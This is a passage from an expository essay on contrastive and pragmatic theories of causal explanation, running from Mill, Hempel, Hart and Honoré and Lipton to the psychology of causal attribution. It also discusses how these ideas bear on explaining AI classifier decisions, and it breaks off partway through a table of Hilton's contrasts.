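# Contrastive and pragmatic explanation: how the question asked determines the right answer, and what this means for explaining AI systems

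## Why-questions, causes and conditions

A contrastive explanation tells someone why one thing happened rather than another. Philosophers, legal theorists and psychologists have studied such explanations because any event has many causes, and which of them a person should hear about seems to depend on what that person had in mind when asking. Pragmatic theories go further and hold that the interests and circumstances of the people involved are part of what makes something an explanation at all. The subject now has practical importance in computing, where engineers have to explain the decisions of AI systems to customers, colleagues, regulators and judges. Each of these explanations starts from a why-question, and the person asking it may not say which alternative they have in mind.

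### Sutton's answer

According to the FBI's history page *Willie Sutton*, someone once asked the American bank robber why he robbed banks, and he replied, "Because that's where the money is." His answer is true but doesn't help the asker. As the psychologists Besch and Gerstenberg explain in *Why Someone Asked ‘Why’*, the asker wanted to know why Sutton robbed banks rather than not robbing them, but Sutton explained why he robbed banks rather than other places.

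Three terms describe what went wrong. The fact is what the asker wants explained, in this case that Sutton robs banks. The foil is the alternative the asker compares it with, the Q in "why P rather than Q?". The asker's foil was Sutton not robbing at all, but Sutton answered as if it were Sutton robbing corner shops. The contrast class, Bas van Fraassen's term, is the set containing the fact and all its foils. The asker's set contained robbing banks and earning an honest living, while Sutton's contained robbing banks, shops, private houses and so on. A listener can miss the difference because the fact and the wording of the question are the same in both cases. *50 words for snow 7* (2017), a post on a philosophy blog, notes that Alan Garfinkel, who developed a contrastive account at about the same time as van Fraassen, told the story with a priest as the questioner, which leaves little doubt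 that the intended foil is an honest life.

Sutton may never have said it. *I rob banks because that's where the money is* (O'Toole, 2013) collects the early printings of the line. Robert Yoder put it in a magazine profile in January 1951, without giving the occasion or naming a questioner. Fourteen months later it appeared in a story by Fred Curran, a reporter who had interviewed Sutton. Sutton had been posing as a messenger boy and stealing jewels from New York society women, including $150,000 worth from one of them, but he went back to banks because jewels were getting hard to sell. Curran quoted him as saying, "That's where the money is. Other people's money." The remark is a good answer in that conversation because the foil is jewels, which Curran has just mentioned. An earlier robber had used the same words just as sensibly. *We specialized on banks because that's where the money is*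 (O'Toole, 2024) reports a 1923 newspaper story in which Paul Perritt, aged 26 and under arrest, explained his gang's choice of target, and the word "specialized" makes the comparison clear.

The same sentence works well for Curran and Perritt but is a joke in Yoder's profile, because readers assume a different alternative in each. In his 1976 memoir, Sutton denied saying the line and blamed a reporter who needed to fill copy. He then gave a different answer, which would have answered the priest's question: "Because I enjoyed it. I loved it."

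### One fire and its causes

A foil fixes a comparison but does not supply any causes. To find causes, people commonly ask whether the event would have happened without a given factor. If it would not have, the factor is a necessary condition of the event, and lawyers call it a but-for cause.

Suppose a house burns down after a worn cable sparks behind a curtain. Without the spark there would have been no fire, so the spark passes the test. So do the oxygen in the room, the current in the cable and, if nothing else nearby would have caught fire, the curtain. The house would also still be standing if the landlord had replaced the wiring in spring, or if the tenant had been awake to put the fire out, so those failures pass too. The list also includes the builder who chose timber over brick, and the builder's parents, and there is no obvious place to stop. Because each factor either passes or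 fails, the test doesn't rank the spark above the oxygen.

A fire needs oxygen as well as faulty wiring, yet an investigator will name only the wiring as the cause, and hardly anyone would object. Picking one or a few of the necessary conditions as "the" cause is called causal selection, and the necessary conditions left out, such as the oxygen, are called mere conditions. The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré thought that ordinary speakers choose mainly by whether a condition is abnormal, meaning that it departs from the usual course of things in the case at hand. Before them, the best-known view was that nothing in the practice was worth defending.

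In *Of The Law Of Universal Causation*, a chapter of his *System of Logic* (1843), John Stuart Mill argues that the real cause of an event is the whole set of its conditions, and that "philosophically speaking" nobody has a right to give the name to one of them alone. His example is a man who eats a certain dish and dies, and who would not have died otherwise. People say the dish killed him, but it does not kill everyone who eats it. His death also depended on his constitution, his state of health that day and perhaps even the weather, and only the combination is invariably followed by death. The set includes negative conditions, the absences of whatever would have prevented the effect. When an army is surprised because a sentinel has left his post, his absence is only the lack of something that would have stopped the surprise. It did not create the enemy or put the soldiers to sleep.

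Mill calls the way people choose among the conditions "capricious", and he tries to show this with the example of a stone that sinks to the bottom when thrown into water. People can equally well say that it sank because the earth attracts it, because it was near enough to the earth for that attraction to outweigh any other, or because it was heavier than an equal volume of water. Any of these passes as the cause in conversation, but Mill thinks none of them deserves to be called the cause in science.

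The word "capricious" fits Mill's other examples less well. When a man slips on a ladder and dies of the fall, people mention the slip but not his weight because, Mill says, everybody takes the weight for granted. When a chairman's casting vote decides a measure, people sometimes call him the cause of all that follows, although his vote counted for no more than any other on the winning side. Mill explains that the speaker wants to hold the chairman responsible. These choices depend on the speaker's purpose and the hearer's knowledge, so a reader can accept all of Mill's cases and conclude that purposes deserve study. Adding a foil gives a reason to choose in the stone example too. If a child asks why the stone sank when the cork floated, the stone's density is a good answer, but the earth's pull is a poor one because the earth pulls on the cork too. The philosopher Peter Lipton later made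 this a rule, the difference condition. Mill was right that nothing in the stone, the water or the earth singles out one condition, but it does not follow that the choice is random.

### Hempel's covering-law model

Carl Hempel developed the main rival account in the twentieth century, which treats an explanation as an argument. Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *The Logic of Explanation*, read "why did this happen?" as "according to what general laws, and by virtue of what antecedent conditions" it happened. Their first example is a thermometer plunged into hot water, whose mercury drops for a moment and then climbs. The glass warms first and widens, which leaves the mercury more room, and then the heat reaches the mercury, which expands much more than glass does. The explanation deduces a description of the event from the circumstances (a glass tube partly full of mercury, surrounded by hot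 water) and the laws of heat conduction and thermal expansion. The deduction must be valid and need at least one law, and its premises must be testable and true. Anyone who had held the premises beforehand could have predicted the event, so "the car turned over because a tyre burst" is at best an incomplete explanation, since nobody could have predicted the accident from the burst tyre alone. Hempel later added a statistical version in which the laws make the event highly probable instead of certain. In his theory, whether an explanation is correct doesn't depend on who is asking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* points out that Hempel agreed an explanation may enlighten one listener and baffle another, but he thought this had no bearing on whether it was correct. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Explanation*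 contrasts his theory, which deals only in logical form, with the approach of ordinary-language philosophers, who study explanation as communication between people.

Mill wanted a full cause and Hempel a sound derivation, but both had in mind a complete account that is the same for everybody. On either view, Sutton's line about the money and "because I enjoyed it" are small parts of the same much longer account.

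### When the complete account is available

Nobody has ever written down the complete account of a house fire or a bank robbery, but somebody can nearly do so for a computer program. This makes AI systems an unusually good case for seeing how useful such an account is.

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into classes. A bank might use one to sort loan applications into those it approves and those it refuses. An input feature is a piece of information the program receives about each case, such as the applicant's income, debts or years in the same job. Developers usually produce a modern classifier by training it, which means running it on past examples and having a computer adjust the numbers stored inside it, often millions of them, until its outputs match the examples well enough. A language model is a program that predicts the next word, or piece of a word, in a passage, and it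 can write a whole reply by doing this repeatedly. Developers train it in a similar way on very large amounts of text. Everyday chatbots run on language models that developers have trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks.

In all these systems, the output follows by arithmetic from the input, the stored numbers and any random draws the program makes. An engineer with access can repeat the calculation line by line. This comes close to what Hempel asked for, though the stored numbers are hardly laws of nature. But an applicant who received the whole calculation would learn nothing from it about why the bank had turned her down.

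An engineer can also carry out the test for necessary conditions by changing one feature of the application, running the classifier again and seeing whether the refusal becomes an approval. This was impossible with the fire, because nobody can burn the house a second time without the curtain. But as with the fire, several conditions may turn out to be necessary. The applicant might have got the loan with a slightly higher income or one debt fewer, or if the bank had set its cut-off a point lower, or if the developers had used a different year's records for training. Each of these can be a but-for cause of the refusal, and whoever writes the letter must still choose among them.

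Explainable AI research tries to give people reasons they can use for what AI systems do. Some of its researchers have adopted the philosophers' vocabulary. *Contrastive Explanation* (2018), which applies fact and foil to automated decisions, cites an argument that contrastive explanations can let a person understand and contest a decision without anyone having to reveal the mechanism behind it. If that is correct, the applicant's letter needed a contrastive explanation rather than more detail.

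### Three claims to keep apart

Writers who say that explanation "depends on the question" may mean that askers want different things, that the same words can pose different questions, or that the correct answer changes with the question. These claims are easy to confuse, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy criticizes defenders of pragmatic theories for this confusion, since they tend to argue as if the fact that context matters to audiences were enough to show that the older models are inadequate.

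Few would dispute that people who ask for explanations want different things. One physicist wants to understand the photoelectric effect, and another the bending of starlight by the sun. The equations of general relativity will satisfy the second physicist but mean nothing to most non-physicists. Hempel could accept all of this, since a theory of what explanations are need not predict which ones people will seek.

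It is also fairly safe to say that the same words can be used to ask different questions. Khalifa, a philosopher who defends the contrastive view, gives a more everyday example than the Sutton story: why did Jane do well in chemistry? Someone comparing her with John may need to hear that she studied and he did not. But if her general diligence went into both chemistry and biology, it cannot explain why her marks in the two subjects differ, so someone asking about that gap needs a different answer. Hempel's followers reply here too that the sentence was merely vague, and that stating the foil shows more exactly which event the asker wants explained. The search for laws and circumstances then goes on as before, so the Sutton story does not refute them.

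The claim that the correct answer changes with the question is harder to establish, and most of the disagreement is about this. It does not follow from the ambiguity of the words, because two questions can share an answer. Yoder, in his profile, wondered whether a banker had once foreclosed on the Sutton family's home. A grudge over that would have explained both why Sutton took to robbery and why he chose banks. A follower of Mill can also say that the correct answer is always the whole set of conditions, and that the question affects only which part is worth stating. To meet this objection, a defender of the claim has to show that someone can cite a genuine cause and still fail to answer. Sutton's remark may be an example. He would presumably have left the banks alone if they had held no money, so the money was a necessary condition of the robberies. But it was there for everyone else in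 New York too, and most of them did not rob banks. His answer lacked explanatory relevance, which is how well a true cause answers the question asked. Mill's follower will say that Sutton gave the priest a true but badly chosen part of the answer. The priest might say that he had received no answer at all, and the anecdote alone cannot decide between them.

A stronger version of the claim holds that even after the asker has specified the fact and every foil, whether a reply explains the fact still depends on what the asker is interested in. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a natural reading of van Fraassen and as the version that would really threaten Hempel's account. If it is right, two people could agree about the event, the alternatives and all the causes, yet disagree about whether the reply explained anything, without either being mistaken.

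## Hart and Honoré: how ordinary inquiry picks out a cause

In *Causation in the Law* (1959, second edition 1985), Hart and Honoré argued that people follow rules, rather than caprice, when they blame a fire on the wiring and leave out the oxygen, although few could say what the rules are. They wanted to identify these rules for a legal purpose. Summers (2018), in *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, collects a long line of English judgments that treat causation as common sense, including Lord Wright's 1942 statement that courts should understand it as "the man in the street" does. If judges mean this, a description of how the man in the street picks causes should also describe much of what happens in court.

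Many philosophers have taken Mill's side. *Fact and Law in the Causal Inquiry* (Broadbent 2009) quotes David Lewis, who called singling out causes "invidious discrimination". But Broadbent agrees with Hart and Honoré that the law has to answer to common sense in a way that philosophers feel they need not. He finds it very plausible that lawyers and ordinary speakers share broadly the same concept of cause, even where the legal version has become technical.

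### General and particular questions

A general question asks why a kind of event happens, such as why worn cables start fires, while a particular question asks why one event happened, such as why this house burned down on Tuesday night. Hart and Honoré thought that scientists typically ask general questions. Lawyers, historians and people in everyday life ask particular ones, often because something unusual has happened.

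The two kinds of question need different amounts of information. Someone who wants to predict fires needs the whole set of conditions, including oxygen, because a fire won't start without it. Honoré's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Causation in the Law*, connects this forward-looking use of "cause" with Mill. Someone asking why a particular house burnt down already knows that there was oxygen in it, as there was last week when it didn't burn. They want to know what was different this time, and one or two conditions are usually enough to answer that.

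Answers to questions about particular events also need less support from laws than Hempel demanded. Hart and Honoré point out that anyone can be sure that a blow made a man's nose bleed without being able to state the conditions under which blows always make noses bleed. *Causing Things and Doing Things* (Steward, 2014) explains that they still held Mill's view that every causal claim about a single case falls under some general principle, but they allowed the principle to be rough and to have many exceptions.

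The idea that science asks general questions and everyday life asks particular ones is harder to defend. Lipton (1992) points out in *Causation Outside the Law* that everyday thought is full of general truths, such as that fire burns, sunlight warms and water quenches thirst. Scientists often study single events. A geologist may ask why one hillside gave way in March when the slopes beside it held, and an air accident investigator may ask why one aircraft came down. Lipton's examples include a coroner who infers a blow to the head from an autopsy, and the inference from the path of Uranus to an unseen planet. Honoré concedes much of this in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, where he sees no reason to think that lawyers explaining an event use different criteria from physical and social scientists. The distinction between general and particular questions still holds, but a person's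 profession is a poor guide to which kind they are asking.

### Explaining an event and assigning responsibility

Hart and Honoré divide particular questions further, according to what the asker already knows. In an explanatory inquiry, the asker does not yet understand what happened. In an attributive inquiry, the asker knows the facts and must decide which known factor bears the responsibility. In *Causal Judgment in Attributive and Explanatory Contexts* (1986), the philosopher of history W. H. Dray illustrates the difference with plane crashes. After one crash, investigators may need months to discover that lightning struck the plane or that a part failed, and they may then trace the failure to a careless mechanic. After another, everyone may know from the start that a part failed, that the mechanic missed the fault, and that the pilot did not use the available procedure for correcting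 it. People then want to know whether the crash was the pilot's doing or the mechanic's. Lawyers mostly ask attributive questions.

Dray doubts that the difference between explanatory and attributive inquiries affects causal reasoning, because Hart and Honoré apply the same rules in both. Suppose investigators trace a crash to a mechanic's negligence, and a court later attributes it to the pilot's failure. If the court is right, the investigators should also have stopped at the pilot's failure, and they need to correct their explanation. On Dray's view, an attributive inquiry is just an explanatory inquiry conducted by someone who intends to ask about responsibility afterwards.

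Causing harm is different from being liable for it. Dray recalls Hart and Honoré's example of a New Yorker who negligently starts a fire that spreads down a row of houses. New York law made him liable only for the first neighbouring house, though he also caused the damage to the others. Honoré reports that some critics ask why rules suited to explanation should decide liability at all, since they can leave someone who was careless for a moment with enormous damages to pay. The critics may be right about liability, but their argument doesn't show that Hart and Honoré misdescribed how people pick causes.

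### The rules of selection

The search for a cause starts from the conditions that were necessary for the event. Hart and Honoré make an exception when two causes would each have been enough alone, as when two hunters shoot the same person at the same moment, because neither shot was necessary. They also exclude factors that played no part in producing the event. For example, a flash of lightning does not cause the thunder, because the electrical discharge causes both.

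To count as a cause, a necessary condition must be either abnormal or a voluntary human act. A condition is normal if it belongs to the "usual state or mode of operation of the thing under inquiry". Oxygen is normally present in a house, so nobody names it as the cause of a house fire. A short circuit is abnormal, so it can be the cause. In a laboratory where the staff take care to keep oxygen out, oxygen is abnormal, and its presence is a good explanation of why the laboratory caught fire.

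What is normal depends on people's habits as well as on physics. In Dray's example, people in a region that has never had a hurricane will say that the hurricane destroyed the houses. Where hurricanes are common, they will blame the owners for not strengthening their houses. The owners' inaction is an omission, which Hart and Honoré allow as a cause when it departs from what people usually do or from what others expect of them, as when someone drives in the dark without lights.

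A voluntary act can be a cause even if it is normal. Hart and Honoré count an act as voluntary only if it is free, deliberate and informed. The teaching notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 12 Hart and Honoré, selections from Causation in the Law* list what disqualifies an act, including poor muscular control, ignorance, duress and the lack of a fair choice. If a man knows that a hurricane is coming and deliberately weakens the bracing of his neighbour's roof, and the roof collapses in the storm, he caused the collapse.

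Whether a condition is abnormal also depends on who is asking. Hart and Honoré imagine a famine in India. A peasant names the drought as the cause, because he is used to a government that keeps no food reserves. Officials of the World Food Authority compare India with other countries, so they name the government's failure to build up reserves as the cause and treat the drought as a mere condition. In another example, a woman whose husband has a stomach ulcer blames his indigestion on parsnips, because he always has the ulcer but only sometimes eats parsnips. His doctor blames the ulcer, because many people eat parsnips without getting indigestion. The peasant and the officials could agree on every necessary condition of the famine and still name different causes, and on Hart and Honoré's account neither would be mistaken.

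A condition that has passed all these tests can still fail to count as the cause because of something that happens later. Suppose a walker throws a lighted cigarette into bracken and starts a small fire. Just as it is going out, a stranger pours petrol on it and the forest burns down. Hart and Honoré say that the stranger caused the forest fire and the walker did not, even if the walker had wanted the forest to burn. If a light breeze had revived the flames instead, the walker would have caused the forest fire. A coincidence can also prevent an earlier act from counting as the cause. If a man knocks somebody down and at that moment a tree falls on the victim and kills him, the attacker caused the bruises but not the death.

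Hart and Honoré explain these limits in a passage that Steward quotes. In the simplest cases of responsibility, somebody acts directly on an object, and people say "He pushed it" or "He broke it". Causing a fire by carelessness is similar if only normal conditions come between the act and the harm, but not if the harm also depends on a stranger's act or a freak event.

There are several exceptions. An attacker is still responsible when the victim has a weak heart, however rare the condition, because the condition existed before the blow. A hurricane that spreads a fire does not break the causal connection if the person who lit the fire had heard the forecast. A car owner who leaves the doors unlocked where theft is common remains a cause of the loss. Someone who bribes or persuades another person to do harm also remains a cause of that harm.

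The rules leave few possible causes for the fire in the house where a worn cable sparked behind a curtain. The oxygen, the current and the curtain are normal, so they are conditions rather than causes. The builder's choice of timber was voluntary, but it is ruled out because the cable's failure years later was an independent abnormal event. The worn cable is a possible cause, and so is the landlord's failure to rewire in spring, if landlords usually replace cables of that age. A housing inspector who compares this landlord with others will probably name the failure to rewire, while a tenant who has never known a landlord to replace anything will name the cable. If an intruder had found the curtain smouldering and poured petrol on it, the intruder would have caused the fire.

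### Normal causes and disputed standards

Lipton thinks the abnormality rule excludes too many causes. Jones may change jobs because he wants more money, which is a normal motive. Smith may die in old age of pneumonia, which kills many old people. A defender of Hart and Honoré could reply that pneumonia was a departure from Smith's own usual state. But that reply doesn't work for Jones, who had presumably wanted more money for years, or for Uranus, whose path was explained by another planet moving normally in its own orbit.

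Lipton has another explanation of why people rarely mention normal causes. Someone who asks why a rock is warm already knows that sunlight warms things, so a speaker assumes they want to hear something else. On this view the sunlight is still a cause, and abnormality is only a rough guide to what the listener doesn't know. The psychologist Denis Hilton had already studied the roles of both abnormality and conversation in how people explain events.

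Lipton also argues that abnormality cannot explain why the wife and the doctor give different answers. The parsnips would explain the indigestion, he says, even if the husband ate them at every meal, and the ulcer would explain it even if most people had one. He overstates the case for the parsnips, because if the husband ate them at every meal and was ill after only some meals, his wife would have to look for another explanation. But that correction fits Lipton's own solution, the difference condition, which attributes their different answers to different foils. The wife asks why her husband is ill today rather than yesterday, and the doctor asks why he is ill when other people are not. Similarly, the drought explains why the famine came this year, and the missing reserves explain why it came to India rather than to a country with full stores.

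Dray finds a partly moral judgment in the famine case that a change of foil does not remove. The officials hold the Indian government to what governments with similar duties and powers generally do, or even ought to do, rather than to its own past behaviour. He finds the same kind of judgment in a quarrel between two English historians over the Second World War. A. J. P. Taylor held that Hitler's pre-war policies were normal for a potential great power, and that the abnormal thing was the failure of the other powers either to keep Germany weak or to help it regain its natural place. Hugh Trevor-Roper objected that Hitler had been far more aggressive than earlier German leaders. Taylor took his standard from several centuries of great-power politics, while Trevor-Roper took his from a much shorter period in which he saw higher standards of conduct.

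The voluntary-act rule also involves moral judgments. Dray cites the American historian Norman Graebner, who attributed the Mexican War of 1846 entirely to the American side. Graebner argued that the United States could have increased its pressure, moderated its demands or let matters drift, while Mexico could only fight or give in, and national honour made giving in unthinkable. Anyone who gives national honour less weight will find Mexico's decision more voluntary, and may count it as a cause too.

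Stating a foil would make such disputes clearer. Taylor could say he was comparing 1939 with a Europe in which the other powers had acted sensibly. But stating this foil would not show that it was the right comparison, and Lipton admits that his theory does not explain why people choose one contrast over another.

### Speeding, lift shafts and likelihood

In Lipton's most effective counterexample, Smith speeds for a while, slows down to a normal speed and then collides with a lorry at a junction. The earlier speeding was a necessary condition of the accident, because without it Smith would have reached the junction at a different moment. It was also abnormal, and no later act or coincidence of the kind Hart and Honoré describe stops it from counting as a cause. Yet nobody would call it a cause of the collision. Hart and Honoré discuss the case themselves and say the answer depends on whether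 the speeding made an accident more likely. Lipton objects that they give this idea only a marginal place in their theory.

Lipton requires any cause to significantly raise the likelihood of its effect, though it need not make the effect likely. Faulty wiring raises the likelihood of a fire, and so does an arsonist. Warm weather raises the likelihood that snow will melt, so normal causes qualify too. To apply the test, Lipton holds fixed everything that had happened up to the time of the suspected cause. For what came afterwards, he assumes only the independent events that people would consider normal. He then asks whether an effect of that type was significantly more likely with the suspected cause than without it. Smith's earlier speeding fails the test because he was driving normally by the time he reached the junction, and the danger there was the same a few minutes earlier or later.

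Lipton's test accounts for an oddity in Hart and Honoré's rules, which is that the order of events can decide whether someone caused a death. Suppose a falling tree badly injures a man, a careless driver then runs him over, and he dies. The driver caused the death, even if the man would have survived being run over had he not already been injured. If the tree instead hits him afterwards, on the way to hospital, the driver did not cause the death. On Lipton's test, a tree that has already fallen is part of the fixed background, and against that background running the man over made his death much more likely. The test leaves out a tree that falls later and unexpectedly. It also fits the role of foreknowledge, because Lipton thinks people add to the background whatever the person acting could foresee.

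The likelihood test also differs from Hart and Honoré's account in some cases of negligence. In an example from *Causation in the Law*, someone negligently leaves a lift shaft open and unguarded. A boy who knows that the lift is not there pretends to be its operator and invites a visitor to step in, and the visitor is hurt. Hart and Honoré hold that the boy's act breaks the causal connection between the negligence and the injury. Lipton disagrees, at least if the boy was only taking advantage of a chance he could not resist. On his view, the open shaft was then a cause because it made the injury considerably more likely, even if nobody would hold the negligent person responsible. If the boy was determined to do harm and would almost certainly have found another way, the open shaft was not a cause. Lipton can therefore separate causation from blame more than Hart and Honoré do.

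But his test also requires judgment. He notes that if every other detail of Smith's journey were fixed, the speeding would raise the probability of the accident from zero to one. The test works only because he leaves some details out, and he chooses which ones partly by what people consider normal, so the test still depends on abnormality. The result also depends on how the effect is described. Honoré's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar theory, which the physiologist Johannes von Kries put forward in 1886 and German civil courts long followed. In one example, someone wrongly blocks a path, and a walker has to take a more dangerous route beside a canal. If the walker falls in, blocking the path raised the likelihood of the injury. If a passer-by throws the walker in, the answer depends on whether falling in and being thrown in are the same risk, which statistics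 can't settle.

### Stapleton's charge and the experiments

The legal scholar Jane Stapleton rejects the whole approach. Summers quotes her calling judges' appeals to common sense "an empty slogan" and "vacuous camouflage". She argues that when judges say that one thing did or did not cause another, they are deciding how far liability should extend, and should give their reasons openly. A related suspicion is that judges are passing moral judgment. *Proximate Cause Explained* discusses a gun dealer's case in which the easy explanation of the ruling is that the court thought the dealer had behaved reprehensibly. Stapleton also objects that Hart and Honoré reported how they themselves used words, when the usage of two Oxford lawyers may not match everyone else's.

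Summers accepts the point about method but notes that the critics rely on their own intuitions too. He replies that psychologists have since tested Hart and Honoré's rules on ordinary people. In an experiment published in 2007, John McClure and colleagues used the forest fire example, varying whether a person or lightning started the fire and whether a person or the wind revived it. Participants rated the human acts as more important causes than the wind or the lightning. Since lightning is itself abnormal, abnormality alone is unlikely to explain this preference. Later studies found the same preference even when the human act and the natural event made the outcome equally probable, so likelihood cannot fully explain it either. These results support Hart and Honoré's separate rule for voluntary acts, which Lipton had hoped to do without.

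Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser tested a different kind of abnormality in 2008. In their story, a receptionist in a philosophy department keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants may take them, but professors are supposed to buy their own. Both groups take pens, despite her repeated reminders of the rule. One morning an assistant and Professor Smith each take one, and later the receptionist needs to write down an important message but has no pens left. Both acts are statistically normal, but only the professor breaks a rule. Participants rated how far each person had caused the problem on a scale from −3 ("not at all") to +3 ("fully"). The professor's average was 2.2 and the assistant's was −1.2. Judging by the published statistics, only 18 people took part, but Summers lists several later studies with the same result.

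Summers takes the assistant's score of −1.2 to mean that people denied that the assistant caused the problem. But the researchers labelled the zero point "somewhat", so the score could also mean that people thought the assistant caused it a little. Mill's followers would accept that second reading, because they would say that both people are causes and that breaking a rule only makes one of them stand out.

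Paul Henne and colleagues (2017) studied omissions such as failing to water plants, and concluded that people name an omission as a cause only when it violates a norm. Adam Bear and Joshua Knobe (2017) found that people combine what usually happens and what ought to happen into a single sense of what is normal.

Summers uses these results against one of Stapleton's best objections. She had pointed out that courts often treat a breach of a rule as the cause of harm even when everyone breaks the rule, and that Hart and Honoré's idea of abnormality could not explain this. The pen experiment suggests that ordinary people do the same. So judges may still be following common sense when they do it, and the phrase "common sense" has more content than Stapleton allows.

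Psychologists disagree about why the professor scores so high, though, and this is a difficulty for Summers. Some think that breaking a rule, like any abnormality, makes it easier to imagine the alternative, in which he left the pen alone. Mark Alicke and colleagues think that people first blame him, because he is "a depraved pen pilferer", and judge him the cause as a result. The original experiment doesn't show which explanation is right, and Summers thinks it is too early to say. If Alicke is right, a court may find that someone caused a harm because it already blames him, and then hold him liable because he caused it. Summers warns that a party's background or likeability in the witness box could then affect the verdict without anyone noticing.

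He offers the experiments only as a source of hypotheses about what judges do, and has not tested them against the cases. He cites Lipton in support of first building a model of ordinary judgment and then comparing it with the law, but Lipton thought this inefficient, because people are surer of their verdicts on particular cases than of any model. Lipton preferred to take cases that courts had decided and ask whether an ordinary person would pick the same cause. Psychologists could run that test by giving the facts of decided cases to people who do not know the outcome.

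The participants in the pen study also had to interpret the question themselves, because nobody told them what to compare the receptionist's problem with. If they compared it with a morning on which everyone followed the rules, the assistant would still have taken a pen and only the professor would have acted differently. The high score for the professor would then be a sensible answer to the question as they understood it. In *Toward a Formal Pragmatics of Explanation*, Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard develop a formal theory of explanation as part of conversation, in which speakers ask and answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. They derive effects of norms on causal judgments from this theory.

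## Hilton: explanation as an answer in a conversation

Denis Hilton's theory is about how people answer causal questions that leave the comparison unstated, like the one in the pen study. He thinks people supply the missing foil from their knowledge of what normally happens, then choose an answer that will be useful to the person asking. The theory grew out of a puzzle about how ordinary people explain each other's behaviour.

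### Kelley's layperson as scientist

In 1967 the psychologist Harold Kelley proposed that people look for the causes of behaviour much as scientists look for causes in general. He took from Mill the rule that a cause is present when the effect occurs and absent when it does not. Suppose John laughs at a comedian. The cause may lie in John, in the comedian or in the occasion, and Kelley thought that an observer needs three kinds of information to decide, which he called consensus, distinctiveness and consistency. Consensus is high if most other people laugh at this comedian too. Distinctiveness is high if John laughs at no other comedian. Consistency is high if John has always laughed at this one.

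If nobody else laughs, and John laughs at every comedian and has always laughed at this one, the cause is something about John. If everybody laughs, and John always laughs at this comedian but at no other, the cause is something about the comedian. If nobody else laughs, and John has never laughed at this comedian before or at any other, the cause is something about that evening. Kelley compared this reasoning to analysis of variance, a statistical method for working out how much each of several factors contributes to differences in a result.

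People in experiments only partly followed the model. Cheng and Novick (1990), in *A Probabilistic Contrast Model of Causal Induction*, review a 1972 experiment in which L. A. McArthur varied all three kinds of information. Consistency accounted for 41% of the variation in how much people attributed the cause to the circumstances, but consensus accounted for only 6% of the variation in how much they attributed it to the person, so they seemed to care little about what others did. According to Alicke, Mandel and colleagues (2015), in *Causal Conceptions in Social Explanation and Moral Evaluation*, a history of the field that Hilton co-wrote, Kelley's comparison with statistics encouraged psychologists to conclude from such results that ordinary people are poor scientists.

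Participants' answers were especially hard to explain in one case, where almost everyone does the thing, the person does it with almost every object, and the person has almost always done it before. Changing the person, the object or the occasion then makes no difference, so on Mill's rule none of them is the cause, as Jos Jaspars and colleagues explicitly concluded in 1983. Yet 45% of McArthur's participants had attributed the behaviour to the person, and another 35% to the person and the object together.

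### Ralph, Sally and the missing cell

Hilton and Slugoski (1986), in *Knowledge-Based Causal Attribution*, solved the puzzle by asking people about different events that fitted this pattern. In one, Ralph trips over Linda while they are dancing. Almost everyone else trips over Linda too, Ralph trips over almost every other partner, and he has almost always tripped over Linda before. In another, Sally buys something on a visit to a supermarket. Almost everyone else buys something there, she buys something in almost every other supermarket, and she has almost always bought something in this one.

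Kelley's three kinds of information have the same values in both stories. But participants said there was something special about Ralph and about Linda, even when the two were apart, and nothing special about Sally, the supermarket or the occasion.

*A conversational model of causal explanation* (Hilton, 1991) shows why with two small tables, which leave out the past for simplicity. A 1 means that the event nearly always happens, and a ½ means that it sometimes happens.

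| Does the dancer trip? | With Linda | With other partners |
|---|---|---|
| Ralph | 1 | 1 |
| Other people | 1 | ½ |

| Does the shopper buy something? | In this supermarket | In other supermarkets |
|---|---|---|
| Sally | 1 | 1 |
| Other people | 1 | 1 |

The experimenters supplied every number except the one at the bottom right, which represents what other people do with other partners or in other shops. Participants had to fill it in from their own knowledge. It is ½ for dancing, because people sometimes trip over each other, and 1 for shopping, because most people buy something on most visits to most supermarkets.

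In the completed dancing table, Ralph's row averages 1 and the row for other people averages ¾, so it makes a difference whether Ralph is the one dancing. Linda's column averages 1 and the column for other partners averages ¾, so it also makes a difference whether Linda is the partner. In the supermarket table, all the averages are 1, so no factor makes a difference.

Strictly, an analysis of variance would also find an interaction in the dancing table, because Ralph and Linda together trip no more often than Ralph does with anybody else. But Ralph already trips every time, so dancing with Linda can't make him trip more often. We would expect these numbers if either clumsy dancer is enough to cause a fall, and the participants described it that way.

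Hilton and Slugoski's abnormal conditions focus model applies Hart and Honoré's rule that people pick out as the cause the condition that departs from the usual course of things. In their first experiment, participants judged the facts about other people informative about Linda, and the facts about Ralph's other partners informative about Ralph. They judged the matching facts about shopping uninformative about Sally and the supermarket. In the second experiment, these judgments predicted which causes people named.

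Hilton and Slugoski took their results to mean that people do not look for causes by Kelley's rule. Cheng and Novick argued that the same results could come from missing information. A full test of person, object and occasion needs eight pieces of information, and most experimenters had supplied only four. If participants filled in the other four themselves, they could have followed Kelley's rule perfectly and still given answers the experimenters did not expect. The evidence favours this reading. When researchers supplied all eight pieces, people's answers came close to those of an analysis of variance, and they made full use of information about what other people did. Hilton accepted this in 1991. He suggested that beliefs such as "most people buy things in supermarkets" are the ordinary person's version of Hempel's covering laws.

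### Five contrasts

Hilton holds that every why-question contains an unspoken "rather than", followed by an alternative called the foil. He gives the example of why the United States dropped an atomic bomb on Japan in 1945. If the foil is defeating Japan by conventional means, the answer is the one American leaders gave, that the bomb would save lives that would be lost in an island-by-island campaign. If the foil is dropping a bomb on North Korea in 1951, the answer may be that the United States had no nuclear retaliation to fear in 1945. The war with Japan was necessary for the decision, but it does not explain why the United States used the bomb rather than conventional means, because the countries would have been at war either way.

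Hilton then applies this to psychology itself. He argues that several theories of how people explain behaviour, which researchers had treated as rivals, concern questions with different foils. For example, suppose a driver uses a bus lane to get to work on time, gets a fine and arrives late anyway.

| What the event is compared with | Theory | A question and answer about the driver |
|---|---|---|
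| The event not happening | Jaspars and colleagues, on Mill's rule | Why did she get a fine rather than no fine? A camera filmed her car. |
| The normal case | Hilton and Slugoski, on abnormal conditions | Why did she use the bus lane today, when she normally doesn't? She had overslept. |
| Another choice | Jones and Davis, on inferring people's motives | Why did she take the bus lane rather than the side streets? It looked quicker. |
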